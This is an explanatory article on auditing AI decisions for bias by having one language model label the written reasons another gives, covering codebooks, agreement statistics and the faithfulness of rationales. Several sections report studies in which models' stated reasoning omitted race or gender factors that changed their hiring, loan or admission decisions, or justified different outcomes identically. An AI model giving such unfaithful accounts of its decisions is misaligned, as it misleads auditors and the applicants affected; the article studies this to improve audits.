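# Using one language model to label the reasons another gives: reliability in audits of AI decisions

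## How an audit collects and labels a model's reasons

A bias audit tests whether a system that makes or advises on decisions treats people differently because of their sex, ethnicity, age or membership of some other group. Such audits are sometimes a legal requirement in hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) refers to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires them for automated employment decision tools. When the system is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the auditor can collect reasons as well as decisions, because the model will usually write out a reason in prose. Decisions alone can show that a model picks women more often than men. The reasons let an auditor check whether the model praises men for their experience and women for their manner, or how often it mentions a candidate's sex.

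Auditors now often use one language model to read and label the reasons another gives. The *audited model* makes the decisions and writes the reasons, and the *annotator model* sorts those reasons into categories. A *rationale* is the written reason, which may be a short justification or a reasoning trace, the text that some models produce before they answer. A *codebook* defines the categories and gives the rules for applying them. *Reliability* is how far repeated or independent labelling of the same text gives the same result, and *validity* is how far a label measures what the auditor says it measures. An annotator that tagged every rationale containing the word "she" as an appeal to gender would be perfectly reliable but have little validity, because a rationale can use the word without appealing to gender.

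### Building the cases and recording the answers

The audit starts with *counterfactual pairs*, each made up of two versions of one case that differ only in a group cue such as a name or a stated gender. In the simplest form, the auditor puts a man's name on one copy of a résumé and a woman's on another, then asks the model about each. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* uses this method and reports that, for a given résumé, the models it tested were more likely to hire a woman and to rate her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her.

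Another form makes the model choose between two people. Rozado (2026) tested 20 models this way in 24 scenarios and described the results in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a January report for the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank. In half the scenarios, being selected was good for the person (a promotion, a mortgage, an organ transplant), and in the other half it was bad (a layoff, an eviction, an arrest). Language models wrote 50 documents for each scenario, such as op-eds, application letters and medical reports. The audited model read two different documents, one headed with a man's name and gender and the other with a woman's, and picked a person. Then, with no memory of the first round, it read the same two documents with the genders swapped.

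Swapping the genders controls for differences between the documents. One document in a pair may well be stronger than the other, but each appears once as a man's and once as a woman's, so a model that ignored gender would pick women half the time. The swap also controls for the order of the candidates. Rozado found that in the favourable scenarios the models chose the first candidate in the prompt 57.2% of the time. Because the documents stay in the same order when the genders are swapped, each gender comes first equally often, and a preference for the first candidate cannot by itself produce a gender gap.

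Twenty models each judged 50 document pairs in each of 12 favourable scenarios, seeing every pair in two presentations. Of the 24,000 decisions, 23,983 were valid, and the models chose the woman in 56.4% of these. When Rozado removed the explicit gender field and left only the names, the figure fell to 54.1%. In the unfavourable scenarios it was 48.7%. Rozado ran the same kind of swap on CVs for 70 professions in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), where models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 valid decisions.

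In the Manhattan Institute study, Rozado used a second model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini, only to find the chosen candidate's name in each response. The sample prompt calls for just that name, but models often answer at length and justify their choices without being asked. The full responses, including the justifications, are public, but the report contains no coding of them. The 56.4% figure therefore describes the models' decisions and doesn't show what reasons they gave for choosing women or men.

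The responses in that archive often include a justification, but some give only a name, which leaves no reason to label. If such responses are more common from some models or in some scenarios, the rationales no longer represent the decisions. An audit of reasons therefore does better to ask for a rationale every time. But the request may alter the decision. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* treats an instruction to articulate reasoning as a possible remedy for bias. An auditor at least has to word the request identically in both halves of every pair and record whether the reason came before or after the choice.

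### Writing the codebook and getting labels back

Haverals and Martin (2025) applied the full procedure to AI rationales in *The human-authorship halo*, but swapped authorship labels rather than demographic cues. They took passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and paired them with AI-written versions in the same styles. Fourteen audited models judged which of two passages better matched a given style and explained the choice, once with correct "human" and "AI" labels and once with the labels reversed. This produced 5,846 pairs of rationales, each pair from the same model about the same two texts.

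The audit's codebook came from a close reading of several hundred rationales. It lists six kinds of argument, including those about whether a text obeys a formal rule, whether its voice sounds natural and whether it is easy to follow. For each kind, a coder records whether the rationale mentions it and whether it counts for or against each passage, and copies at least one snippet as evidence. Coders don't judge whether the claims are true. If a rationale praises a haiku for its syllable count, the coder records an argument about form even if the count is wrong.

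The coders also did not know which authorship labels the audited model had seen. Haverals and Martin could arrange this easily because they had the coders read about "Version A" and "Version B". It is harder with hiring rationales, which are full of names and pronouns. An auditor can replace these with neutral ones before labelling, but where gender is part of the argument itself, the edit either still reveals the gender or distorts the reason.

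Next, the auditors turn the codebook into a prompt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), a study of the coding of political texts, uses a template with seven parts: a role for the annotator, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, the category definition, the classification rules, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) is a close precedent for labelling AI rationales, because it labels reasoning traces from a test of social stereotypes. Its prompt tells the annotator to assess only the trace and not to solve the original problem. The prompt lists eight behaviours, such as attributing a trait to a social group without support from the context, with definitions and examples. It requires a 1 or a 0 for each behaviour in a fixed machine-readable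 format, with no other text.

A program then parses the replies, some of which will break the required format. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which assigns job descriptions to official occupation codes, prompts the model again after a malformed reply until it returns exactly one code. That keeps the dataset complete, but a well-formed label can still be wrong, and the retries can hide cases that were hard for the model. It seems prudent to log the failures and count them separately for each group, because losing more rationales about women than about men would change the audit's sample unnoticed.

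The last step is to compare the labels between groups. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) sorted the jobs, industries and adjectives a model proposed for female and male profiles into categories, then used a chi-square test to check whether the counts differed by more than chance would explain. This simple comparison can mislead when the rationales come from head-to-head choices. In Rozado's favourable scenarios, it would compare about 13,500 responses that chose a woman with about 10,500 that chose a man, but the two groups don't concern the same documents. If a model picked the same document both times, that document appears once in each group. If it picked the woman both times, two different documents appear in the women's group and none in the men's. A difference in stated reasons could therefore come from the documents.

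Keeping the pairs together avoids this. Haverals and Martin found 1,204 pairs in which both rationales argued about a formal rule. In 30.1% of those pairs, the argument switched sides when the authorship labels were swapped, although the texts stayed the same.

### One rationale, two careful coders

A small case shows where the labelling gets difficult. The following rationale is invented, as are the codebook and the two coders. The audited model has compared two applicants for a post as warehouse manager:

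> Maria Jensen is the stronger candidate. She has run a larger warehouse than the other applicant has and holds the required safety certificate. Her collaborative style would suit the site, and she would bring a different perspective to an all-male management team. Gender played no part in this recommendation.

The codebook has four categories, and a rationale may fall under several of them.

| Category | Definition in the codebook | Coder A | Coder B |
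|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Cites experience, skills or credentials | 1 | 1 |
| Personality | Cites temperament or manner | 1 | 0 |
| Group membership | Cites sex, ethnicity, age or another group | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness disclaimer | States that the choice was fair or ignored group | 1 | 1 |

Coder A reads "collaborative style" as a remark about Maria Jensen's manner. Coder B treats it as a skill that managers need and has already counted it under qualifications. On group membership, A argues that "a different perspective" on an all-male team makes sense only if the point is that Jensen is a woman. B replies that the sentence mentions the team's sex but doesn't give hers as a reason, and that the perspective might come from having run a bigger warehouse. Neither coder has been careless. A third coder might choose the same label as A because the last sentence contains the word "gender",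 a reason A would reject. Evidence snippets are useful because they show when two identical labels are based on different words.

More rules would settle most of the ambiguity in labeling. The auditor could decide that job-related social skills count as qualifications, that an indirect appeal to group counts as group membership, and that a bare denial belongs only under the disclaimer label. There is evidence that such rules help with human-written text. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one underspecified codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models' labels also came closer to the humans' labels, though two small older models did worse with the longer instructions. Nakamura and colleagues doubt that rules can remove all the ambiguity,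 since some texts can be read in more than one way.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of codebooks for model annotation, reports that different models can resolve a judgment differently when the codebook leaves it unstated. If the auditor in the invented case had left the four definitions unchanged, whether Maria Jensen's rationale counted as an appeal to gender might have depended on which model labeled it.

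### Extracting, tagging and scoring

Asking who won in the invented case is *extraction*, because the answer, Maria Jensen, is in the text and anyone can check it. Rozado's study used gpt-4.1-mini for this task. Extraction can fail only in fairly visible ways, such as when the audited model refuses to choose or gives a name that matches neither candidate.

*Tagging* a reason means deciding whether its text falls under a category, as coders A and B did. The answer depends on both the codebook and the wording, and some texts may have no single right answer.

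*Scoring* rates a rationale, for example by how convincing it is on a scale from 1 to 10, or by whether it is better than another. Most research on "LLM-as-a-judge" concerns scoring. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the practice as using a strong model to score, rank or compare other models' responses in order to approximate human preferences. According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), judges commonly either choose between two responses or give one response a number against set criteria. Good scoring results carry over only partly to tagging, because a model that tends to prefer the answers people prefer may still be unable to tell a rationale that appeals to gender from one that denies doing so.

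Researchers call the model a "judge" whether it tags a trace or scores it, which makes the two tasks easy to confuse. Ramineni and colleagues use the word for their tagging model, but their paper also includes, as a baseline, a prompt from earlier work for scoring a trace's bias from 0 to 5. A trace gets a 1 if it acknowledges a stereotype without reinforcing it and a 2 if it tends to reinforce one. Maria Jensen's rationale could get either score, and the number would not show whether the judge had reacted to the all-male team or to the disclaimer.

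People can also score a model's reasons. In the 2025 study *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?*, a human analyst sorted models' justifications for picking job candidates into poorly, moderately and highly justified. These grades record how well the reasons supported the choice, but not what kind of reasons they were.

### Why auditors automate, and the alternatives

The number of cases in a counterfactual design grows quickly, and it has to be large because the gaps are often small. With only 200 decisions, chance alone would commonly move the share of women chosen by three or four percentage points in either direction, enough to make a result like 56.4% uncertain. Ramineni and colleagues ran 31,372 questions through eight combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, producing 250,976 traces. At one minute per trace, a single reader would need more than 4,000 hours, or over two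 years of full-time work. Haverals and Martin estimated that their smaller corpus would take hundreds of hours of human time. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise says that model judges caught on because manual annotation is slow and costly, and because disagreement among annotators makes it hard to reproduce.

For a small audit, human coders are the obvious alternative to a language model. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, one author coded the model's outputs and the others checked every code until they reached consensus. *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?* relied on one author for the textual analysis, for consistency, but if a lone coder interprets a category idiosyncratically, that interpretation affects the whole dataset and nobody else is there to notice. Paid crowd workers cost less than specialists. However, on the political texts used by Nakamura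 and colleagues, recent language models agreed with the three doctoral students who served as human coders better than 165 crowd workers did.

A word dictionary is even cheaper. The auditor lists terms for each category and a program counts them, with the same result on every run. Nakamura and colleagues observe that such rules are trivial to replicate but usually less valid. In the invented rationale, a list containing "woman", "female" and "gender" would flag the model's denial that gender mattered but miss the all-male management team.

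In many audits, people label a small sample and the annotator model labels the rest. The human labels then serve as reference labels for checking the model's. In *BiasTrace*, two people labelled 100 traces before the annotator, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the full set. On two of the eight behaviours, missing logic and unresolved reasoning, its labels matched the human labels so poorly that Ramineni and colleagues dropped both from the analysis.

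## What a stated reason shows about the decision

Even if the two coders in the invented warehouse case had agreed on every label for Maria Jensen's rationale, they still wouldn't know whether the audited model chose her because of the larger warehouse, because she is a woman, or because her document came first in the prompt. The labels only describe the text of the rationale. Finding the cause of the decision means learning what the model would have done with a different input, which requires changing the input and running the model again.

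*Faithfulness* is how far a rationale reports the factors that produced the decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of models that rank summaries, contrasts faithful explanations with rationalised ones, which persuade human readers but cite features that did not cause the ranking. A rationale can also leave out a factor that mattered, even if everything it includes is true. Because rationales can omit real factors and cite ones that had no effect, an auditor can't safely infer from a group's absence in them that a decision was fair, or from its presence that the decision was biased.

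### From silence about a group to a fair decision

Imagine that an annotator model reads 5,000 hiring rationales and tags none of them as an appeal to gender. The auditor would like to report that gender did not affect the decisions. Written out, the argument is:

1. The annotator model tagged no rationale as citing gender.
2. The annotator model missed none that did.
3. Whenever gender changes a decision, the rationale for that decision cites gender.
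4. Therefore, gender changed none of the decisions.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Human coders can label a sample themselves to test whether the annotator missed anything. However, no check on the labels can support premise 3, because that premise is about the audited model. Experiments have repeatedly shown the premise to be false.

In a classic demonstration, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, the models' answers shifted significantly, but their written reasoning did not mention the added text. Turpin and colleagues also designed a test from questions about social stereotypes. According to *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the explanations models give on this test can mask social bias.

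Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also found bias that models' stated reasons did not mention, in this case in résumé screening. They varied the race and gender that a résumé signalled and asked models whether to interview the candidate. The models showed little bias when given a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt also described a real company's culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Neither a keyword search of the rationales from the biased conditions nor a review of them by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender.

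Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a scenario where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés, the decision changed when the demographic signal changed, but the reasoning never acknowledged a demographic factor. Every prompt had warned against discrimination, so the silence may partly reflect the warning. A real employer might well include a similar warning, so an auditor still couldn't conclude from such silence that demographics played no part. In a separate experiment on open models, Karvonen and Marks neutralised the patterns of internal activity that track race and gender, and the gaps typically fell below 1%, which is direct evidence that the models' information about the group was driving the gap.

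A rationale that doesn't mention the group is some evidence of a fair decision only if rationales cite the group more often when it affects the decision than when it doesn't. *Walk the Talk?* compared how much each concept in a question changed a model's answer with how much the model's explanation implied that it did. On 30 stereotype questions, the explanations consistently omitted identity concepts regardless of their effect on the answer. When models behave like that, the omission is not evidence that the decision was fair or unfair.

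A rationale can leave out one reason without inventing the others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it does not mention a hint in the prompt. Similarly, a model that rejects a candidate partly because of their name may cite only a certificate missing from their résumé, and the missing certificate may really have counted against them. An auditor who finds an unmentioned influence has learned that the rationale is incomplete, but can't conclude that the stated reasons had no effect on the decision.

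### Searching for influences that the reasoning omits

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* so that it could also find influences nobody had thought to test. They looked for *unverbalized biases*, factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites as a justification. They use "bias" descriptively, so a legitimate criterion that goes unmentioned would also count. They tested seven models on 1,336 hiring decisions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

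Language models propose the candidate biases. First, a program sorts a task's inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 receives these 30 inputs, but none of the tested model's answers, and lists concepts that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. For each concept, it writes one instruction for making the concept more prominent in a text and another for removing it.

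GPT-4.1-mini follows these instructions to write two versions of each input. In one gender test, Christopher Taylor becomes Christina and "he" becomes "she", while the school grades stay the same. Rewriting can change too much, such as by adding new qualifications to a résumé that was only meant to be lengthened. GPT-5.2 therefore reviews the rewrites, and this review removed 42% of the candidate concepts.

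The tested model then decides on both versions. The statistical test, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the decision flips. If the concept had no effect, about as many decisions would flip one way as the other, and the test measures how unlikely the observed imbalance would be in that case. Because they test dozens of concepts at once, Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of concepts. They start with up to 200 inputs per concept, double that at each stage, and drop concepts that have almost no chance of reaching significance.

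GPT-5-mini, the annotator model, judges whether the reasoning cites the concept as a factor in the decision, both in responses to the original inputs and in responses to the flipped pairs. The search drops any concept that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of either set. Repeating a fact from the application is not supposed to count as citing it. On 100 responses that two of the researchers also labelled, GPT-5-mini matched the human verdict 84 times. Its errors were mostly false alarms, in which it marked a concept as cited when it wasn't, so they make the search miss real unverbalized biases more often than report false ones.

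As a further check, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply specific biases and either hide them or state them openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. In the six misses, GPT-5-mini wrongly labeled related words in ordinary financial reasoning as citing the bias.

The search flagged 52 unverbalized biases, with gaps that averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. The table shows how many of the seven models each kind appeared in.

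| Task | Favoured women | Favoured minority applicants | Other preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish speakers (1) |
| Loans | 5 | 2 | Proficient English (3), formal tone (2) |
| University admissions | 3 | 4 | None |

The total of 52 overstates the variety because the search often proposes one idea in several forms. For example, six of the hiring concepts concern gender. About a third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, although every bias passed the stricter paired test. The intervals come from a formula for independent samples, which tends to make them too wide because it ignores the pairing. Repeat runs better show how stable the findings are. In five searches of Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, a gender bias appeared every time and a bias for minority ethnicity only twice.

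An audit can reach the wrong conclusion even when every label is correct, as one loan application shows. The applicant is a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, citing an implausible income for a janitor and possible fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude approved the loan and described the same figure as a "strong income level". A careful coder would label both rationales as arguments about income. Over 1,490 such pairs, Claude approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the pairs where the decision changed.

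A single flip is weak evidence that ethnicity changed the decision, because the models answered with some randomness and only once per version. Some rationales may omit ethnicity because it made no difference. But chance can't explain all of these omissions. Arcuschin and colleagues report that between 5% and 20% of pairs flipped. Even at 20%, a six-point gap means that ethnicity accounts for about three flips in ten, yet the reasoning cites it in only 1.7% of flips.

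### The same justification for different numbers

A hiring decision usually has no correct answer to compare it with. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which probability theory determines how much a piece of information should count. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue. The model is given the proportions and the colour of one chip, but not which urn the chip came from. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. The model must rate the participant's reliability from 0 to 1, explain the rating in two or three sentences, and judge which urn the chips came from.

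Suppose 80% of the chips in the red urn are red and 80% of those in the blue urn are blue. A participant with a reliability of 0.8 would report "red" with probability 0.68 if the urn is red and 0.32 if it is blue, so the report roughly doubles the odds on the red urn. With a reliability of 0.5, both probabilities are 0.5 and the report gives no information about which urn it is. Arnold and colleagues therefore count an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the participant.

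Ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models played the game under 22 descriptions of the participant, 30 times each, for 6,600 sessions. The descriptions ranged from "another participant" to "a Black male professor", and the evidence was identical across them. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna at high reasoning effort had the widest gap, declining to assess 46% of Black-described participants and 9% of white-described ones. Among the participants it assessed, it trusted the Black-described ones slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. An audit that discarded the declined cases would therefore have found a small bias in favour of Black-described participants. The gap in declining was far from universal, as Claude Opus 5 never declined and the larger OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, declined white-described participants somewhat more often than Black-described ones.

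The justifications give little sign of any of this. In one session with a Black male professor, luna wrote that it had made no adjustment for race, gender or profession, and assigned 0.5. Opus wrote that a white participant had no track record and that there was no reason to discount the report, and assigned 0.9. Arnold and colleagues found the same justification given for values from 0.5 to 1.0. They take this to suggest that the written reasoning is a rationalisation unrelated to the number.

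A model's stated reason seems to have some relation to its decision. When luna remarked that a participant had no track record, it declined in 82% to 88% of cases, compared with about 30% of its sessions overall. The remark is therefore a good guide to whether luna declined, but a poor one for Claude Sonnet 5, which declined in only 13% to 35% of cases after the same remark. The remark doesn't show what part the participant's description played in either model's decision.

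Arnold and colleagues coded these justifications with a dictionary rather than a language model. The dictionary sorts texts by their wording into lines of reasoning, such as naming a protected attribute or declaring the description irrelevant. They tuned it against samples they had read until fewer than 13% of the justifications in every configuration fell into the leftover category. That target measures how many justifications were given a category, not whether the category was correct.

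Even with perfect coding, counts of identity words would have misled an auditor about which groups the model was declining. Luna at high effort declined 67% of participants described as "Indigenous", its highest rate for any single word for race or nationality, but cited identity in only 3% of its justifications for doing so, compared with 65% for "Black" participants. An audit that relied on mentions of identity would have flagged the treatment of Black participants but missed that of Indigenous participants. When the OpenAI models played in Spanish, they never named *negro* in their justifications for declining, but they named the identity in 70% of those for *afrodescendiente*.

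### From a cited group to a biased decision

The reverse inference is that if a rationale cites the group, the group swayed the decision. This assumes that whatever a rationale cites affected the decision.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast is a good test of this, because it writes about demographics far more freely than the other models that Arcuschin and colleagues studied. On unaltered university applications, Grok cited perceived minority status in 67.5% of its responses and GPT-4.1 in 6.0%. In admissions, Grok wrote that an applicant's likely minority background "adds diversity value". In loan decisions it noted such facts and dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A codebook with a single category for group membership would give both remarks the same label.

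Grok may well favour minority applicants, as its admissions remark suggests, but the only evidence for this here is what Grok wrote. It cited minority status so often that the search dropped the concept at the first check, before comparing Grok's decisions on paired applications. The search therefore can't support the claim by Arcuschin and colleagues that the bias operates identically in Grok and GPT-4.1.

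Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether the factors that explanations cite are the ones that matter. They changed one factor at a time and recorded how often the model's output changed. In 57.6% of responses from a model acting as an advisor, changing some factor that the explanation left out altered the output more often than changing the weakest factor it cited. For a model that monitored prompts, the figure was 25.8%. Pawar and colleagues still found useful information in the cited factors, so a cited factor is worth investigating, but the citation doesn't establish what drove the decision.

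*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared labels on models' reasoning with the code those models wrote, which is unusually easy to inspect. Nine models wrote programs to score job candidates, university applicants or patients. GPT-5.1 labelled the reasoning before each program as biased or unbiased, and an automatic analysis looked for lines in the program that raise or lower a score because of gender, race or another sensitive attribute.

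Biased reasoning was strongly associated with biased code, but labelling a reasoning trace as biased does not establish that the resulting code is biased. In the medical task, GPT-5.1 labelled 74.3% of the traces as biased, and Sun and colleagues report that these led to biased code "in 56.1% of the cases". It is unclear whether this is a share of the biased traces or of all traces. On the first reading, about 44% of the biased traces were followed by code with no detectable bias; on the second, about a quarter were.

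One model also wrote biased code after unbiased reasoning. When asked to evaluate candidates for a computer-teaching programme, it reasoned that it should be cautious about bias and avoid disadvantaging certain groups. It then wrote a program that gives an extra point to any applicant who is male or from a minority.

It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the annotator's errors inflate the count. Sun and colleagues had people label 216 traces, drawn equally from each combination of reasoning label and code label, so GPT-5.1 had labelled the reasoning in 108 of them unbiased. Its labels matched people's on 81.94% of the traces, leaving 39 disagreements. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 84.71%. If that score is for detecting biased reasoning, as is usual, the figures are consistent only if GPT-5.1 labelled all 39 disputed traces unbiased and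 people labelled them biased. In that case, people saw bias in more than a third of the reasoning that GPT-5.1 had labelled unbiased in the sample. The teaching example looks genuine, but many of the other cases may be labelling errors.

Asking for reasoning also changed the code itself, lowering the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in hiring. The study gave 18 models anonymised résumés whose languages and hobbies hinted at ethnicity and gender. Asking for a short rationale before a head-to-head choice raised the average gap in win rates between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall direction. If an auditor asks for reasons but the employer's version returns only a verdict, that version's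 decisions may differ from the ones the auditor saw.

### Why label rationales anyway

Stated reasons matter partly because people will read them. A rejected applicant, or a court hearing the applicant's complaint, may have the model's rationale but no way to rerun the model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests whether explanations of denied requests give the person recourse, meaning something the person could change to get a different outcome. A fixed set of rules makes the decisions, so the true reasons are known exactly. Of the explanations that gave valid recourse, 23% were incomplete. A complete explanation can also be useless to the applicant if every reason in it rests on a fact that nobody can change.

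An auditor could compare the recourse that stated reasons offer different groups. If rejected men are typically told they lack a certificate, while equally qualified women are told they lack presence, the men get more useful advice. That is unequal treatment even if both groups are rejected at the same rate and neither reason was the real one.

Labelling can also find, with little effort, bias that a model states openly. Models do cite many of the factors that affect their decisions, including some with large effects. In one of the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, living near the job raised a candidate's acceptance rate by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location in every flipped case. Across tasks, they checked 1,042 pairs of a concept and a model in which at least one decision flipped. The reasoning cited the concept more than half the time in 55% of the pairs, and at most a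 tenth of the time in 27%. Some openly stated preferences would matter even without proof that they changed a decision. For example, a university would have to answer for a written remark that an applicant's race "adds diversity value".

Rationales are also a source of hypotheses. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) takes cases in which a model gives a missing fact as its reason for rejecting an option, inserts that fact, and asks the model again. In one example, the model switched to the option it had rejected and cited the inserted sentence, so the stated reason had made a difference. Labels could show an auditor which reasons are common enough to be worth testing this way. They might also suggest hypotheses that the auditor would not get from reading the inputs. For example, nothing in the janitor's application points to fraud, but a label for suspicions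 of fraud would show the auditor that the model had raised it.

The most secure use of labels is to study the rationale as an outcome in its own right, which doesn't require the rationale to be faithful. *Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes holding the evidence fixed, changing an irrelevant cue, and checking whether both the decision and the explanation stay the same. If only the cue has changed, a systematic difference in the arguments must come from the cue. Haverals and Martin found such a difference when the authorship labels changed, with arguments about form often switching sides.

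For the janitor's loan, the useful label is whether his income appears in the rationale as a reason for or against approval. Over many such pairs, an auditor could learn whether Claude doubts high incomes more often when the applicant is white. That finding would hold even if these doubts never caused a rejection, as long as the annotator model makes the same errors at the same rate on both versions of the application.

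## Agreement between annotators and the validity of their labels

Any comparison of the reasons a model gives for men and women depends on the labels, so an auditor has to check how accurate they are. The usual evidence is how often two sets of labels agree. Agreement of 95% can mean very different things, depending on whether the second set came from another run of the same annotator model, a different model or people.

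*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reliability for models that label business texts. The table lists these in its first three rows, followed by accuracy and validity. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the next.

| Check | What the auditor compares | How it can succeed while the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
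| Repeat reliability | Several runs of one model with one prompt | A different wording of the prompt would change the labels |
| Cross-prompt reliability | One model under several prompts for the same task | Other models interpret the category differently |
| Cross-model reliability | Several models under the same instructions | All the models make the same mistake |
| Accuracy | The annotator model's labels and reference labels | The reference labels don't capture what the auditor wants to measure |
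| Validity | The labels and what the auditor says they measure | |

### Stable labels

The easiest kind of reliability to achieve is agreement between repeated runs of the same model. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a study of institutional communication rather than AI rationales, the model Qwen3.5 scored documents from 0 to 5 on three scales, one of them for concern about safety. Over five runs, the intraclass correlation was at least 0.994. This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between documents rather than between runs, so 1 means perfect agreement. According to the study, such consistency does not make the scores valid, since a model can make the same error on every run.

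An auditor can make repeat reliability look perfect by removing the randomness from the annotator's answers. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, object that fixed settings only reproduce one of the answers a model might have given. They had three models choose the best of five AI answers to each test question, and repeated this 100 times with different random seeds. Agreement among the models ranged from 17% to 100%, though the extremes were rare and half of the repetitions fell between 39.5% and 46.9%. Models have improved greatly since, but an auditor who labels everything once with fixed settings still can't tell which labels were close calls. Labeling each rationale several times with some randomness would show which ones a person ought to read.

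The evidence on how much prompts affect results seems contradictory. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a study of ratings predicted from survey answers, describes an experiment in which Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer tried 100 wordings of one rating task, from 32 telegraphic words to 563 words of Shakespearean prose. The wording had little effect on the correlations between measurements. Camuffo and colleagues, however, found that choices such as category wording, prompt phrasing and model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

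*The signal is the ceiling* offers one explanation, that Asirvatham and colleagues varied the text around the task but not the task itself. In the invented warehouse case, a more formal prompt probably wouldn't change how a model labels Maria Jensen's rationale, but adding a rule about indirect appeals to gender might. Correlations can also hide a change that matters to an audit. If one prompt raises every rating by the same amount, its ratings still correlate perfectly with the other prompt's, but more rationales may cross the threshold for a label.

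### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 rationales. Both tag 20 of them as citing gender, each tags another 30 that the other does not, and neither tags the remaining 920. They agree on 940 rationales, or 94%, but they agree on only 20 of the 80 that at least one of them tagged.

Each coder tags only 5% of the rationales, however, so they would agree on most of them even if they tagged at random. By chance, both would apply the tag in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases and both would withhold it in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, for a total of 90.5%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

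κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The low value here reflects a real problem, because both coders applied the tag to only 20 of the 80 rationales that at least one of them tagged. A third coder who never used the tag would agree with either of them 95% of the time, more often than the two agree with each other, but would have a kappa of 0.

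Kappa depends on how common the category is. If each coder had tagged half of the rationales, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. An auditor should therefore report the counts as well, and not assume that the category with the lowest kappa has the worst definition.

*Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance, but it can handle more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales on which small disagreements count for less than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and in this example it is also about 0.37. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) treats 0.667 as the threshold for even tentative agreement.

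### Accuracy without validity

Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help when both sets of labels share the same fault. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how researchers check models' labels, found that the most common method was to compare them with reference labels, which 22 papers did for 39 tasks. Five of these papers didn't report how well their human annotators agreed with one another, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. The review concludes that such comparisons are meaningful only if the reference labels are valid.

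Annotators can agree and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model praises women for their temperament and men for their ability, but the codebook defines "personality" as any adjective that describes the candidate. Two careful coders follow the rule and tag "experienced" and "certified" as well as "warm". The annotator model follows it too, so its accuracy against their labels is high. The label still doesn't measure temperament, and any gap between men and women could come entirely from words about experience.

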